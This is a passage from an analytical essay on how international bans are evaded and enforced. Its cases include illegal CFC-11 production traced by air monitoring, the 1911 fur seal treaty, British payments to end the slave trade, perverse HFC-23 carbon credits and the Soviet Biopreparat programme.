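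Large companies mostly stayed out of this market. Seized CFCs often contained impurities that could damage an expensive cooling system, and an established business did not want trouble with the tax authorities. In the formula for when breaking a ban pays, a big firm had a larger L than a garage, and possibly a higher p. DeSombre expected the smuggling to fade as conversions got cheaper and drivers replaced their old cars. That expectation was reasonable for a market that depended on old equipment, but manufacturers of new products could also want CFCs.

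### CFC-11 in Chinese foam

CFC-11 was once a standard blowing agent, the chemical that forms bubbles in the plastic of insulating foam. Most of it stays in the foam and leaks out over decades, so buildings and refrigerators continued to release CFC-11 after the global production ban of 2010. Scientists expected these emissions to decline steadily, but in 2018 they reported that emissions had risen after 2012.

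The most common replacement in developing countries was HCFC-141b. It does only 7 to 10 percent as much damage to ozone as CFC-11, but the protocol restricts it too. The phase-out of such chemicals in developing countries began in 2013, according to *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* (Western, Redington and colleagues, 2022). From then on, a foam maker who had given up CFC-11 faced a shrinking supply of the legal replacement and had to consider switching again.

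The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, collected evidence in 2018 that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces were using CFC-11. Producers and traders told EIA's sources that most of China's foam industry still used it because it was better and cheaper than the alternatives. Some companies made their own, and others bought it from factories whose locations they kept secret. The companies' statements about their own use are good evidence because the companies had nothing to gain by confessing. The claim about most of the industry is weaker because a trader may not know what competitors use and has an interest in saying that everyone does it.

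Air measurements provided separate evidence, as the scientists involved explain in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced ‘mystery emissions’ of CFCs back to eastern China*. Stations far from industry can show that the world total of CFC-11 is rising but not where the gas comes from. Two stations nearer to industry, on Jeju Island in South Korea and Hateruma Island in Japan, recorded short spikes of CFC-11 when polluted air blew past, and these spikes had grown since 2013. The scientists used weather data to simulate how the air had travelled and worked out which pattern of emissions would produce the spikes.

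Researchers found that eastern China, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, emitted about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, more than doubling its earlier emissions. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride, which is used to make CFC-11, were also high there, which suggests that factories in the region were making the gas as well as using it.

Production must have been much larger than 7,000 tonnes a year, because new foam retains most of its gas. The Ozone Secretariat's *CFC-11* reports that the protocol's experts estimate undisclosed production between 2007 and 2019 at 320,000 to 700,000 tonnes. World production peaked at about 400,000 tonnes a year in the late 1980s. Roughly 300,000 tonnes of the illegal gas may still be in foam, and will leak out unless somebody destroys it.

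The experts estimate undisclosed CFC production at 10,000 to 40,000 tonnes a year in 2007–2012 and 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year in 2013–2018. Because the estimate begins well before the shortage of HCFC-141b, restrictions on that replacement can't explain why the cheating started, though they are consistent with its growth after 2013. Lower cost and better foam are likelier reasons for the early years. The next section covers the international money China had received to close its CFC factories.

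Global CFC-11 emissions began to fall after 2018, and emissions from eastern China had dropped substantially by 2019. The Chinese government had promised a crackdown and introduced new laboratory methods for detecting CFC-11 in products. Public exposure and enforcement are the most likely causes of the fall. The legal replacement was still being phased out, so the incentive to use CFC-11 should have been growing. This makes the case a fairly good test of whether verification works, although annual estimates are too coarse to show whether China's emissions began to fall before the problem became public in 2018.

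However, detection was slow. If the experts are right about 2007, some producers sold the gas for about eleven years before anyone traced it to their region, and later enforcement could not undo those sales. The scientists also say they could not have traced the gas if the factories had been a few hundred kilometres further west or south, or in India, Russia, South America or most of Africa, where there were too few monitoring stations.

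Eastern China accounts for at least 40 to 60 percent of the rise in global CFC-11 emissions, and nobody has attributed the rest to a particular region. Other CFCs may also have unexplained emissions. *Joint inference of CFC lifetimes and banks suggests previously unidentified emissions* (Lickley, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) estimates that emissions in 2014–2016 included about 23,000 tonnes a year of CFC-11, 18,000 of CFC-12 and 8,000 of CFC-113 that leaks from old equipment and foam could not explain. These figures depend on how long each gas survives in the atmosphere, and the paper's estimated lifetimes are shorter than the usual ones, which makes the emissions estimates larger.

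Some of these emissions may come from permitted production. The protocol lets companies make CFCs as feedstock, a raw material for another chemical, if governments report the amounts. Bourguet and Lickley (2024), in *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product*, attribute about 90 percent of CFC-113 emissions in 2015–2019 to production of the common refrigerant HFC-134a. They conclude that much of the CFC feedstock made for this refrigerant probably went unreported, most likely in developing countries. A factory that makes and consumes the CFC in one continuous process doesn't have to report it, so missing reports don't always mean a violation.

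### Mercury in small-scale gold mining

The Minamata Convention on Mercury, which took effect in 2017, requires parties to reduce and, where feasible, eliminate the use of mercury in small-scale gold mining, but it does not forbid it. Miners mix mercury with crushed ore, where it binds to the gold, and then heat the mixture until the mercury evaporates. This is cheap and quick, but it poisons the miners and people nearby. A country with a significant amount of such mining must write a national plan that includes steps to end the worst methods, such as burning the mixture in the open.

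The convention restricts supply more firmly. Parties may not open new mercury mines and must close existing ones within fifteen years of joining. Until then, gold miners may not lawfully use mercury from those mines. Countries can still export mercury from other sources for gold mining if the importing government consents in writing. Smugglers can use this legal trade as cover, as they did with the trade in recycled CFCs in the 1990s.

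Gold cost about $2,600 an ounce at the start of 2025, passed $4,000 that October and passed $5,000 in January 2026. A miner who recovers one gram less each week without mercury would lose about $84 a week at the first price and $161 at the last. But a higher price can also favor switching, because some mercury-free equipment recovers more gold than mercury does. The extra gold pays for the equipment sooner when the price is high, provided that the miner can borrow the money to buy it.

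Smugglers supply some of the mercury. In June 2025 Peruvian customs officers at the port of Callao seized about four tonnes of it, hidden among gravel in a shipment from Mexico to Bolivia. One large seizure is weak evidence that trafficking has grown with the gold price, since customs officers may have searched harder. Measuring the effect of the gold price would require estimates of mercury use at the mines before and after the price rose.

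## Can states be paid to give up a profitable activity?

A foam maker or gold miner will often keep using the cheaper method unless somebody covers the difference. Governments have sometimes offered each other similar compensation. In 1911 the United States and Russia promised Canada and Japan a share of their sealskins in return for an end to seal hunting at sea, and the agreement lasted thirty years. A century earlier, Britain had paid Portugal and Spain to give up the slave trade, but their traders carried on. The Montreal Protocol's fund has paid poorer countries since 1991 to give up CFCs and similar chemicals. It had mixed results in China, which closed the CFC factories it had declared while other factories made the gas in secret.

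### Sharing the seals

Northern fur seals spend most of the year at sea and come ashore to breed on a few islands. The largest herd bred on the Pribilof Islands, which the United States acquired with Alaska in 1867. Hunters on land could pick out young males, which the herd could spare because one male mates with thirty or more females. Hunters at sea shot whatever surfaced, and *History of Scientific Study and Management of the Alaskan Fur Seal* (Scheffer, Fiscus and Todd, 1984) reports that these hunters killed mainly females. A female at sea in summer was often pregnant and had left a pup on shore, which starved without her. NOAA's *North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty of 1911* therefore counts three dead seals for each female shot.

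The Pribilof hunters killed about 103,000 seals a year between 1871 and 1889, but only about 17,000 a year over the next twenty years. The American government blamed the drop on the sea hunters, who took nearly 60,000 seals in 1891 alone. But Scheffer and colleagues think that the earlier killing on land must also have included many females and could have caused a slow decline by itself.

The United States and Russia owned the main fur seal breeding islands and forbade their own citizens to hunt at sea, which left sea hunting to Canadians and Japanese. Canada, for which Britain negotiated, had no breeding islands, so if sea hunting ended, the herd's recovery would benefit other countries.

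Rules that bound only some of the seal hunters had already failed. In 1893 an arbitration tribunal set a closed season and a protected zone of 60 miles around the Pribilofs, but these applied only to Americans and British subjects. Japanese ships arrived in 1901, and soon 30 to 50 of them a year were hunting in the Bering Sea, free of the rules that bound their Canadian competitors. *The North Pacific Sealing Convention*, a 1911 editorial in the *American Journal of International Law*, explains that by then a deal with Britain was worthless without one with Japan, and that Japan would expect the same compensation.

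Britain wanted cash for the Canadian sealers' losses. The United States refused to pay for ending a business that, in the editorial's words, "already was no longer profitable". This is probably close to the official American view, because Chandler Anderson, who signed the treaty for the United States, was on the journal's editorial board. The same editorial calls the Japanese sealing business profitable.

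The governments agreed on payment in skins. Under the treaty, printed in the U.S. Government's *International Convention—Fur Seals* (1911), the United States had to deliver 15 percent of its yearly land catch to Canada and another 15 percent to Japan. The shares applied to both number and value, so the United States could not hand over only the worst skins. Russia made the same promise. Japan, which had a small herd, promised 10 percent to each of the other three.

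An example with invented numbers shows why everyone could gain. Suppose a skin sells for $30 and costs $5 to obtain on land but $20 at sea. At first the owner of the islands takes 15,000 skins a year, while the Canadian and Japanese fleets take 5,000 each.

| Arrangement | Skins a year | Island owner's profit | Canada's profit | Japan's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea hunting continues | 25,000 | $375,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
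| Same catch, all on land | 25,000 | $400,000 | $112,500 | $112,500 |
| Herd recovers | 50,000 | $800,000 | $225,000 | $225,000 |

In this example everyone gains even before the herd grows, because hunting on land is much cheaper. The last row is also realistic, since the American harvest under a later treaty reached 50,000 to 65,000 seals a year, according to NOAA.

The gains would take years to arrive, however, and the United States insisted on its right to stop the land hunt while the herd recovered. Canada and Japan might then have received nothing from their 15 percent shares in return for giving up sealing. So the United States paid each of them $200,000 in advance. It also promised each at least 1,000 skins a year, or $10,000 in years when it allowed no commercial killing. It could recover these sums from later skins, which is why the editorial calls the advance "merely a loan". In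 1912 Congress stopped commercial killing for five years.

Enforcement relied on patrols and control of the market. Naval officers of any party could seize another party's sealing ship on the high seas, but only the ship's own government could try the crew. The treaty exempted indigenous hunters who used canoes and no firearms. Patrols could not seize ships from countries outside the treaty, but those ships were barred from using the parties' ports or selling their catch in the parties' markets. Skins from these herds could be sold there only with an official mark and certificate. Exclusion from these markets was a serious obstacle because the leading firms that dressed and dyed sealskins were in London.

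Scheffer and colleagues conclude that the treaty effectively ended sea hunting. The number of pups born on the Pribilofs rose from about 82,000 in 1912 to about 530,000 by 1940, or nearly 7 percent a year. The share of pups that died also fell, from an estimated 13.5 percent in the summer and autumn of 1896 to no more than about 3 percent during the recovery. Starvation explains only part of the difference, since many of the 1896 deaths came too early in the summer for orphaned pups to have starved.

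Japan ended the treaty by giving a year's notice in October 1940. *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State* (1940) contains Japan's proposals for a replacement, which were to allow sea hunting, set the total number of seals at 850,000 and stop sharing skins. In June 1941 Grew, the American ambassador, suggested that Japan might be retaliating for the American decision to end a commercial treaty, or might expect large profits from sealing. He doubted that the profits would be large without access to the American market. He also noted that Japan had been asking for changes for many years, so the approach of war can't be the whole explanation.

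The recovery had made cheating or leaving more attractive. In the invented example, Japan's share of the recovered herd is worth $225,000 a year. If the larger herd let Japanese ships take 25,000 skins a year at sea, at a profit of $10 each, they would earn $250,000 a year until they depleted the herd again.

FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* finds a strong incentive to comply in a clause that let any party end the agreement nine months after an unresolved violation, since everyone would then lose, including the violator. But the 1911 treaty had no such clause. A party could end it only after fourteen years, with a year's notice. The nine-month rule can therefore help explain compliance only with the 1957 treaty, which brought back the 15 percent shares.

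### Britain and the slave trade

Britain banned its Atlantic slave trade in 1807 and pressed other countries to follow. Abolitionists at home demanded it, and British sugar planters did not want rivals in Cuba and Brazil to keep importing captives. In 1815 Portugal agreed to end its slave trade north of the equator. Britain paid it £300,000 for ships that the British navy had already seized and cancelled what remained of a £600,000 loan. In 1817 Spain agreed to end its slave trade completely by May 1820, in return for £400,000.

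Britain paid Spain in 1818, more than two years before the full ban on the slave trade took effect, and could not take the money back. The Spanish king put the money towards a squadron of Russian warships. It did not reach the people who would lose by the ban, so slave traders in Havana had as much reason to continue as before.

Britain's 1817 treaties with Spain and Portugal let each country's warships search the other's merchant ships for captives, which was unusual at the time. Special courts in Sierra Leone, Cuba and Brazil, with one judge from each of the two countries, decided whether a captured ship was a slave ship. If the judges disagreed, they drew lots to choose which country's arbitrator would settle the case. The courts could confiscate the ship and free the people on board, but they could not punish the crew.

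Slave traders exploited gaps in enforcement. In the early years, a naval captain who stopped a ship carrying shackles and huge cooking pots but no captives usually had to let it go, because the courts needed evidence of captives. Spain accepted such equipment as evidence in 1835, and many traders then switched to the Portuguese flag. When Britain authorised its navy to seize Portuguese slavers in 1839, traders made more use of the American flag, since the United States refused to let British officers search its ships.

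Brazil, which became independent in 1822, also agreed to end the slave trade, in exchange for British diplomatic recognition. Like cash, recognition was hard to withdraw once given. Brazil's ban took effect in 1830, but historians estimate that traders landed roughly three-quarters of a million captives there after that date, and more than half a million in Cuba after 1820.

Banning the slave trade raised the profit on a successful voyage. Sugar and coffee planters still wanted labour, so scarcity pushed up the price of captives in the Americas while weaker demand held it down in Africa. Patrols caught perhaps one slave ship in five. If each voyage costs 100 and one in five loses everything, the trader breaks even if the other four bring in 125 each. Slave traders could earn far more than that, and they paid officials in Cuba a bribe for each captive landed.

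Force had more effect than payment. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and seized or burned slave ships. Brazil's parliament passed a new law against the trade that September, and this time the government enforced it. Arrivals of enslaved Africans fell from around 50,000 in 1849 to about 3,000 in 1851. Historians disagree about how much of this was due to the navy, because the Brazilian government had other worries, including slave revolts and the planters' debts to the traders. The trade to Cuba survived until the 1860s, when it collapsed after the United States agreed in 1862 to let British ships search American vessels and Spain finally took enforcement seriously.

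The payments helped Britain obtain the legal right to search Spanish and Portuguese ships, a right the navy used for decades. But they did little to change what the Spanish and Portuguese governments wanted.

### Paying the extra cost of a substitute

China and India would not join the Montreal Protocol without help, which was one reason for creating the Multilateral Fund. Rich countries could easily afford it. The EPA put the protocol's benefits to the United States alone at about $3.6 trillion, according to FAO. All donors together pledged $5.1 billion to the fund between 1991 and 2025, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. The fund had approved $4.5 billion of spending and paid out $3.9 billion by 2025. Its 10,584 projects in 144 countries received an average of roughly $420,000.

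The fund pays the "agreed incremental cost" of giving up a chemical, which is the protocol's term for the extra cost of new equipment, plus any increase in running costs for a limited period, minus any savings. Suppose a refrigerator factory spends $600,000 on new equipment, of which $100,000 is for expanding its output. The substitute adds $80,000 to its running costs during the period the fund covers, and the new process saves $30,000 in energy. The incremental cost is $500,000 + $80,000 − $30,000, or $550,000. Paying only the extra cost limits the reward for having polluted. The carbon credits for destroying the waste gas HFC-23 lacked this safeguard.

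A payment on this basis equals the gap between the banned activity and the lawful one, so S = B − A in the formula for when breaking a ban is profitable. With that formula's starting values, the gap is 30 and the other losses from getting caught are 50. A payment of 30 then lowers the detection chance needed to deter cheating from 0.6 to 30/80, or 0.375. This works only while the payer can still withhold money, so the required chance returns to 0.6 after the last instalment.

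The fund therefore pays for large projects in instalments. One HCFC agreement that UNEP published required the government to confirm that it had an enforceable system of licences and quotas before it could receive more money. Such agreements also require an independent check that the country has met its targets. Auditors visit factories that make the banned chemical, compare their output with the raw materials they used, and confirm that the owners have dismantled the equipment.

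China was the most important test. In 1999 the fund agreed to give it $150 million to close its CFC factories over the following decade. The World Bank (2014), which managed the project, credits the closures with contributing directly to global compliance. According to an announcement republished by the Brazilian environmental group Pick-upau, China had shut 31 factories that made CFCs or halons, a related group of chemicals, before it closed the last ones. The World Bank (2013) reports that China finished closing its CFC and halon capacity nearly three years early, which would be 2007.

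That is also the first year for which the protocol's experts estimate undisclosed production of CFC-11. The coincidence may mean little, since a factory could lawfully declare its output before then. But demand for the gas had not disappeared, and closing the known factories removed the illegal producers' lawful competitors. It isn't clear whether any of the illegal producers had received money from the fund. If they hadn't, threatening to withhold payments from the declared factories could not have deterred them.

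The fund's auditors could visit a factory to confirm that it had closed, but these visits could not reveal a new one in another province. Finding it required air measurements or a tip-off, and someone had to keep looking after the project ended. China could still lose the money it was receiving to phase out other chemicals. In 2013 the fund offered it up to $380 million to end production of HCFCs by 2030, according to UNEP's *UN to Support China to Phase out Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2013). The money also covered idle factories, which could otherwise have started up as the working ones closed. The risk of losing funding may have given Beijing a reason to crack down on CFC-11 once the evidence was public, though its reputation was also at stake.

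The violations led the fund to review its checks. Its executive committee discussed reports on monitoring, verification and enforcement in China, according to the Ozone Secretariat. In July 2026 the committee decided to try out projects to improve atmospheric monitoring (Multilateral Fund, *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee*, 2026). But in Kigali that November, the full meeting of the parties failed to agree on arrangements for new regional monitoring stations, according to the Ozone Secretariat. So the monitoring gaps that made CFC-11 hard to trace may last for some time.

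The fund now also covers HFCs, which warm the climate but do not destroy ozone. Many factories adopted HFCs to replace earlier chemicals, and the rules that the Ozone Secretariat sets out let these factories claim money again for replacing HFCs. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the fund had approved $174.5 million for the first stage of HFC plans in 91 countries. Almost all parties had met their first HFC targets.

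The latest budget gives some support to Barrett's worry that rich countries might stop paying. The protocol's technical advisers estimated that the fund would need between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion for 2027–2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The previous three-year budget was just under $1 billion, according to IISD, a policy institute that reports on environmental negotiations. In Kigali the parties agreed on $695 million, of which only $360 million is new money. The other $335 million was left unspent from earlier years, though, so the donors may have cut their contributions because the fund was slow to spend what it had.

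### When payment worked

Paying states to give up an activity was easiest when ending it produced gains that could be shared with them. Sea hunting wasted so many seals that stopping it could make both the island owners and the hunters richer. Rich countries gained so much from protecting the ozone layer that they could cover other countries' costs and still be much better off. Ending the slave trade also had enormous benefits, but these went to people who would otherwise have been enslaved, and those people had no means of compensating Spain or Portugal. Britain had to pay out of its own taxes, and it offered much less than the trade was worth to the traders and planters.

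The payer also had to be able to verify that the activity had stopped. Sealing ships hunted in open water, where they could be seen, and buyers of sealskins could check for an official mark. Inspectors could confirm that a declared CFC factory had closed, but nobody was looking for hidden factories.

The timing of the payments also mattered. Spain received all its money before its full ban began, so none could be withheld if it broke the ban. Canada and Japan received their skins at the end of each season, so the United States could have withheld the next delivery from a country that cheated, although the 1911 treaty had no rule for doing so. The fund could likewise withhold instalments, but only until a project ended, while the ban on CFCs was permanent. To keep that power, the donors would have had to spread the money over a much longer period and keep checking compliance for as long as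 they paid.

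## What happened when factories were overpaid to destroy a waste gas?

Unlike the Montreal Protocol's fund, the carbon market under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change did not limit payments to a factory's extra costs. It offered chemical plants roughly four to thirty times the cost of burning HFC-23, a waste gas.

HFC-23 forms when factories make HCFC-22, a refrigerant that is also a raw material for plastics such as Teflon. The process adds fluorine to chloroform, and molecules that pick up too much fluorine become HFC-23. A plant typically makes 1.5 to 4 tonnes of HFC-23 for every 100 tonnes of HCFC-22. The gas has few uses, so plants in developing countries mostly released it. It lasts about 228 years in the atmosphere, and a tonne of it warms the climate more than 10,000 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide. Engineers can reduce the waste by adjusting the process, but getting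 rid of nearly all of it requires an incinerator.

### Credits worth more than the refrigerant

Under Kyoto's Clean Development Mechanism, a project in a developing country earned one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another gas, that it kept out of the air. Companies and governments in richer countries bought the credits and could then emit that much more themselves. The rules counted a tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a plant's gain from destroying a tonne was

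11,700 × (credit price − destruction cost per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent).

*Submission to the CDM Executive Board on HFC-23 CDM projects* (Schneider, Graichen and Stricker, 2004) calculated the gain for three combinations of price and cost.

| Credit price | Destruction cost | Gain per tonne of HFC-23 | Gain per kg of HCFC-22, at 4% waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | $0.80 | $25,740 | $1.03 |
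| $5 | $0.50 | $52,650 | $2.11 |
| $10 | $0.30 | $113,490 | $4.54 |

A kilogram of HCFC-22 cost about $1.70 to make. With credits at $5, a plant could have thrown the refrigerant away and still made money. Schneider and his colleagues warned that someone might build a plant just to earn the credits.

The regulators tightened the rules by barring new plants and capping the credits that existing plants could claim. Credits covered HCFC-22 output only up to the plant's peak in the early 2000s, and a waste rate of at most 3 percent or the plant's lowest past rate, whichever was lower. But a plant still lost money by lowering its waste rate. A plant that made 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year and could claim for 3 percent waste would earn credits on 300 tonnes of HFC-23. If it halved its waste, it would lose the credits on 150 tonnes, worth $7.9 million a year using the middle row of the table.

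The plants' monitoring reports suggest that their operators understood this. *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues*, a 2010 request to the regulators from the campaign group Carbon Market Watch, analysed 163 of these reports. Most plants ran at or just above the highest waste rate they could claim credits for, although their rates had varied much more before the scheme. Two plants, one in China and one in Mexico, used up their yearly allowance early, then made much less HFC-23 per tonne of refrigerant during a whole monitoring period without credits. Another plant made 15 to 20 tonnes of HCFC-22 a day until it reached its limit, then cut back or shut down, and restarted on the first day of the next crediting year.

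Lambert Schneider, who had helped write the 2004 warning, also found in a 2011 article that plants cut or stopped production when they could earn no more credits. Calel (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, quotes his conclusion that the scheme's rules, not market demand, determined how much these plants produced. The waste rates come from only two plants, but each comparison is of the same plant with and without the payment, which is better evidence than exists for most of the cases so far.

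Russian plants sold credits under a related Kyoto scheme. One of them, KCKK Polimer, had a waste rate of only 1.06 percent in 2004. *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects* (Schneider and Kollmuss, 2015) found that this plant and another made far more waste gas after crediting began in 2008, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*.

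Plants had to burn the extra HFC-23 to earn credits, so most of it never reached the air. The harm came from the credits, which let buyers emit more carbon dioxide in return for the destruction of gas that would not otherwise have existed. Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016), in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects from the Clean Development*, argue that plants nearly offset this harm by also destroying gas that earned them nothing, because the limits on credits stayed fixed while refrigerant production would probably have grown. They estimate that across 12 plants between 2006 and 2013, this unpaid destruction almost equalled the undeserved credits.

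That estimate depends on how much gas the plants would have released without the scheme, which nobody could observe. The highest of the three projections assumes that each old plant's emissions would nearly triple by 2013, based on a forecast that included new factories. But even if the credits matched real cuts in emissions, the buyers overpaid. HFC-23 plants had received 540 million credits by July 2015. China taxed the revenue at 65 percent, but in the middle row of the table, a plant would still have kept about $14,600 per tonne of HFC-23 after the tax and the cost of destruction.

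Calel explains why the scheme's board found it hard to stop paying. Once a plant is making the gas, the gas is burned if the board issues credits and released if it refuses. The plant's owner knows the board would rather have it burned, so a threat to refuse isn't believable. Barrett found the same weakness in treaty punishments that hurt the countries imposing them.

The board did become stricter, though. In 2010 it suspended the crediting rules for HFC-23 (Carbon Market Watch, 2011), and a later version of the rules assumed a waste rate of only 1 percent. The buyers then withdrew. From December 2012, New Zealand barred its companies from using HFC-23 credits, and the European Union did the same after April 2013.

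### When the credits lost their value

By 2014 carbon credits sold for well under €1. Öko-Institut's *Options for continuing GHG abatement from CDM and JI industrial gas projects* puts the cost of running a plant's existing incinerator at €0.06 to €0.07 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent. That is about €900 to €1,000 per tonne of HFC-23, using the newer global warming potential of 14,800. This cost was small, but the plants had no other income from destroying the gas and could save the money by releasing it.

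India allowed its plants to release the waste gas from the end of their carbon credit projects in 2013 until 13 October 2016, when the government ordered them to incinerate it. In November 2013 the campaign group EIA reported assurances from officials or plant operators that no Indian plant was releasing the gas. Aircraft measurements suggested that a substantial share of it was escaping in the summer of 2016.

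Some plants in the developing world kept destroying HFC-23 after the credits ended. Stanley, Say and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions* that world emissions would have been about 20,800 tonnes in 2014 if destruction had ended with the credits. Emissions estimated from air measurements were 14,500 tonnes. The 6,300-tonne difference suggests that many incinerators were still running, since the credits had paid for the destruction of 9,000 tonnes at their peak.

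The gap then reversed. China reported cutting its HFC-23 emissions by 45 percent in 2015, 93 percent in 2016 and 98 percent in 2017. Together with India's order, these cuts should have left world emissions at about 2,400 tonnes in 2017. Using air measurements, Stanley and colleagues found that emissions were 12,500 ± 700 tonnes higher than that, and in 2018 they reached a record 15,900 ± 900 tonnes.

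HFC-23 emissions fell by about 11 percent between 2014 and 2016, although China's reported cuts alone should have lowered them by 72 percent. HCFC-22 production fell by 6 percent over the same period, and when it recovered in 2017, HFC-23 emissions rose too. Emissions would be expected to follow production in this way if plants were still releasing much of their waste. Stanley and colleagues also consider whether hidden factories were making HCFC-22. At a waste rate of 3 percent, the unexplained emissions would require more than 400,000 tonnes of unreported HCFC-22, compared with reported world production of 947,000 tonnes. That much would be difficult to hide, so it seems more likely that most of the unexplained emissions came from known plants that failed to destroy their waste.

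### A duty to destroy the gas

The Kigali Amendment of 2016 brought HFCs under the Montreal Protocol. Since January 2020, or the date they joined if later, parties have been legally required to destroy the HFC-23 from their HCFC and HFC factories "to the extent practicable". Projects supported by the protocol's fund may release HFC-23 equal to no more than 0.1 percent of the main product's weight. By November 2026, 176 of the protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica.

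By the reported figures, the duty is working. TEAP's *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026) reports that factories generated 23,809 tonnes of HFC-23 in 2024 and released only 1,003 tonnes. Factories made about 990,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 as a raw material that year, plus some for refrigeration, so the release was close to what the 0.1 percent standard would allow.

TEAP's "bottom-up" estimate starts with these government reports and adds other known sources. For each one, the experts use national figures where these exist. Otherwise, they multiply the amount of a chemical that factories make or use by the fraction expected to escape as HFC-23.

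| Source | Tonnes of HFC-23 a year |
|---|---|
| By-product emissions that parties reported for 2024 | 1,003 |
| Turning HCFC-22 into ingredients for plastics | 100–1,000 |
| Waste and products leaving HCFC-22 plants | 10–1,000 |
| Electronics, fire protection and very cold refrigeration | about 300 |
| Other known sources | about 130–220 |
| **All known sources** | **1,500–3,500** |
| **Inferred from the atmosphere** | **14,000 ± 1,000** |

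The "top-down" estimate is based on air measurements instead of the reports. Five remote stations, in Ireland, California, Barbados, American Samoa and Tasmania, measure how much HFC-23 is in the air. Scientists then use a model of how air mixes and how quickly the gas breaks down to calculate the emissions that would produce the measured rise.

The calculation is fairly robust because the gas lasts so long. In 2018 its concentration rose by 1.1 parts per trillion. One part per trillion throughout the atmosphere weighs about 12,400 tonnes, so the rise amounts to some 13,600 tonnes. Emissions must also have replaced the gas that broke down that year, which was about 1/228 of the roughly 385,000 tonnes already there, or 1,700 tonnes. The total is 15,300 tonnes, close to the full model's 15,900.

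Other known sources therefore explain little of the gap. Even at the top of TEAP's range, more than 10,000 tonnes a year are unexplained. Reactions in the air that turn other chemicals into HFC-23 add at most about 200 tonnes. If HCFC and HFC factories emit the rest, and they correctly reported how much HFC-23 they generated, roughly half of it is escaping instead of 4 percent.

A plant can also report zero emissions without lying. TEAP describes an operator who tests the main vent four times a year and happens to do so while the gas is going to the incinerator. The operator may never test the waste water or the tanks of by-product hydrochloric acid, both of which can carry HFC-23 out of the plant. If nobody treated the acid, it alone could release about 700 tonnes of HFC-23 a year worldwide.

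The credit scheme had stronger checks because plants were paid only for gas they could document destroying. World emissions fell from 13,300 tonnes in 2006 to 9,600 in 2009, partly because of the credits and partly because richer countries cut their own emissions. Under Kigali, most plants receive no payment for each tonne they burn, and switching off the incinerator saves about €1,000 a tonne. That saving is a small incentive to break the ban, but it is enough if the chance of detection is close to zero.

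The Mexican plant that made less waste gas when it couldn't earn credits later received money from the protocol's fund and so had to undergo independent verification. Mexico's reported emissions fell from 129 tonnes in 2021 to 400 grams in 2024. The verification makes this figure more credible than an unverified report of zero, though no air measurement has confirmed it.

### Where the missing gas comes from

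China reported 938 of the 1,003 tonnes for 2024, but a country that measures carefully will report more than one that doesn't, so this doesn't show that China is the worst offender. Measurements from the station on Jeju Island in South Korea that helped to trace CFC-11 are better evidence against China. *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* (Adam, Western and colleagues, 2024) used them to estimate that eastern China alone emitted 4,300 ± 700 tonnes more in 2022 than the government reported for the whole country, which is about a third of the global gap. Eastern China's emissions fell from about 8,000 tonnes in 2018 to 5,600 in 2023, so some plants may have started destroying more of their gas.

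About 8,300 tonnes of the 2023 emissions came from outside eastern Asia, and scientists can trace only a small part of that to particular places. The monitoring gaps that limited the search for CFC-11 also hide any emissions from India and Russia. India reported zero emissions from its five plants in 2023. Russia reported about 1,100 tonnes for 2021 to the UN climate convention but zero under the Montreal Protocol. The two figures might differ because some countries do not subtract the gas they destroy or collect when they report to the climate convention.

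The Jeju measurements also cannot show which factory released the gas, or whether it came from HCFC-22 production or a process that nobody has measured properly. Adam and colleagues think under-reporting by HCFC-22 producers is the main cause, but they accept that other sources may be larger than estimated. China introduced a national standard for measuring and reporting these emissions in March 2026, too late to affect the 2024 figures.

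The discrepancy was one of the more contentious subjects at the parties' meeting in November 2025, according to IISD. The parties responded by inviting countries to examine their own emissions and explain their methods, but only China, the European Union, Peru and Russia sent further information. TEAP says that only inspections of individual plants, by their operators or national authorities, can confirm whether the reports leave anything out, but those operators and authorities also supplied the figures.

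## Why did the chemical weapons ban get inspectors when the biological weapons ban did not?

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans weapons that spread disease, required neither reports nor inspections, while the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 requires both. A fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, and chemicals used in medicines, pesticides and flame retardants can also be used to make nerve agents. Under either ban, inspectors would therefore have to enter private companies that had nothing to do with weapons. American chemical firms helped write the rules for such visits, but American drug firms were much warier of them. In 2001 the US government ended the talks on biological inspections, though it also had reasons of its own.

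### The Soviet programme behind Biopreparat

Britain's draft of the biological convention included on-site verification and a ban on research. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the United States and the Soviet Union dropped both when they negotiated the final text. President Nixon had already ended the American programme in November 1969, partly because officials thought biological weapons had little military use, and the United States then destroyed its stocks.

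In the Soviet Union, by contrast, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a huge expansion of the biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before the country signed the convention. A secret edict ordered the creation of Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian organisation but reported to the armed forces' General Staff. The cover was plausible because the Soviet Union had a large industry that grew microbes for medicines and food supplements.

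Kenneth Alibek, once Biopreparat's deputy director for science, put the programme's total staff at about 70,000, including some 40,000 in Biopreparat, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, plus a test range on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight of the sites were standby plants that together could have started making thousands of tons of germ weapons within a year of an order to prepare for war. Before such an order, a visitor might have had trouble telling one of these plants from a drug factory.

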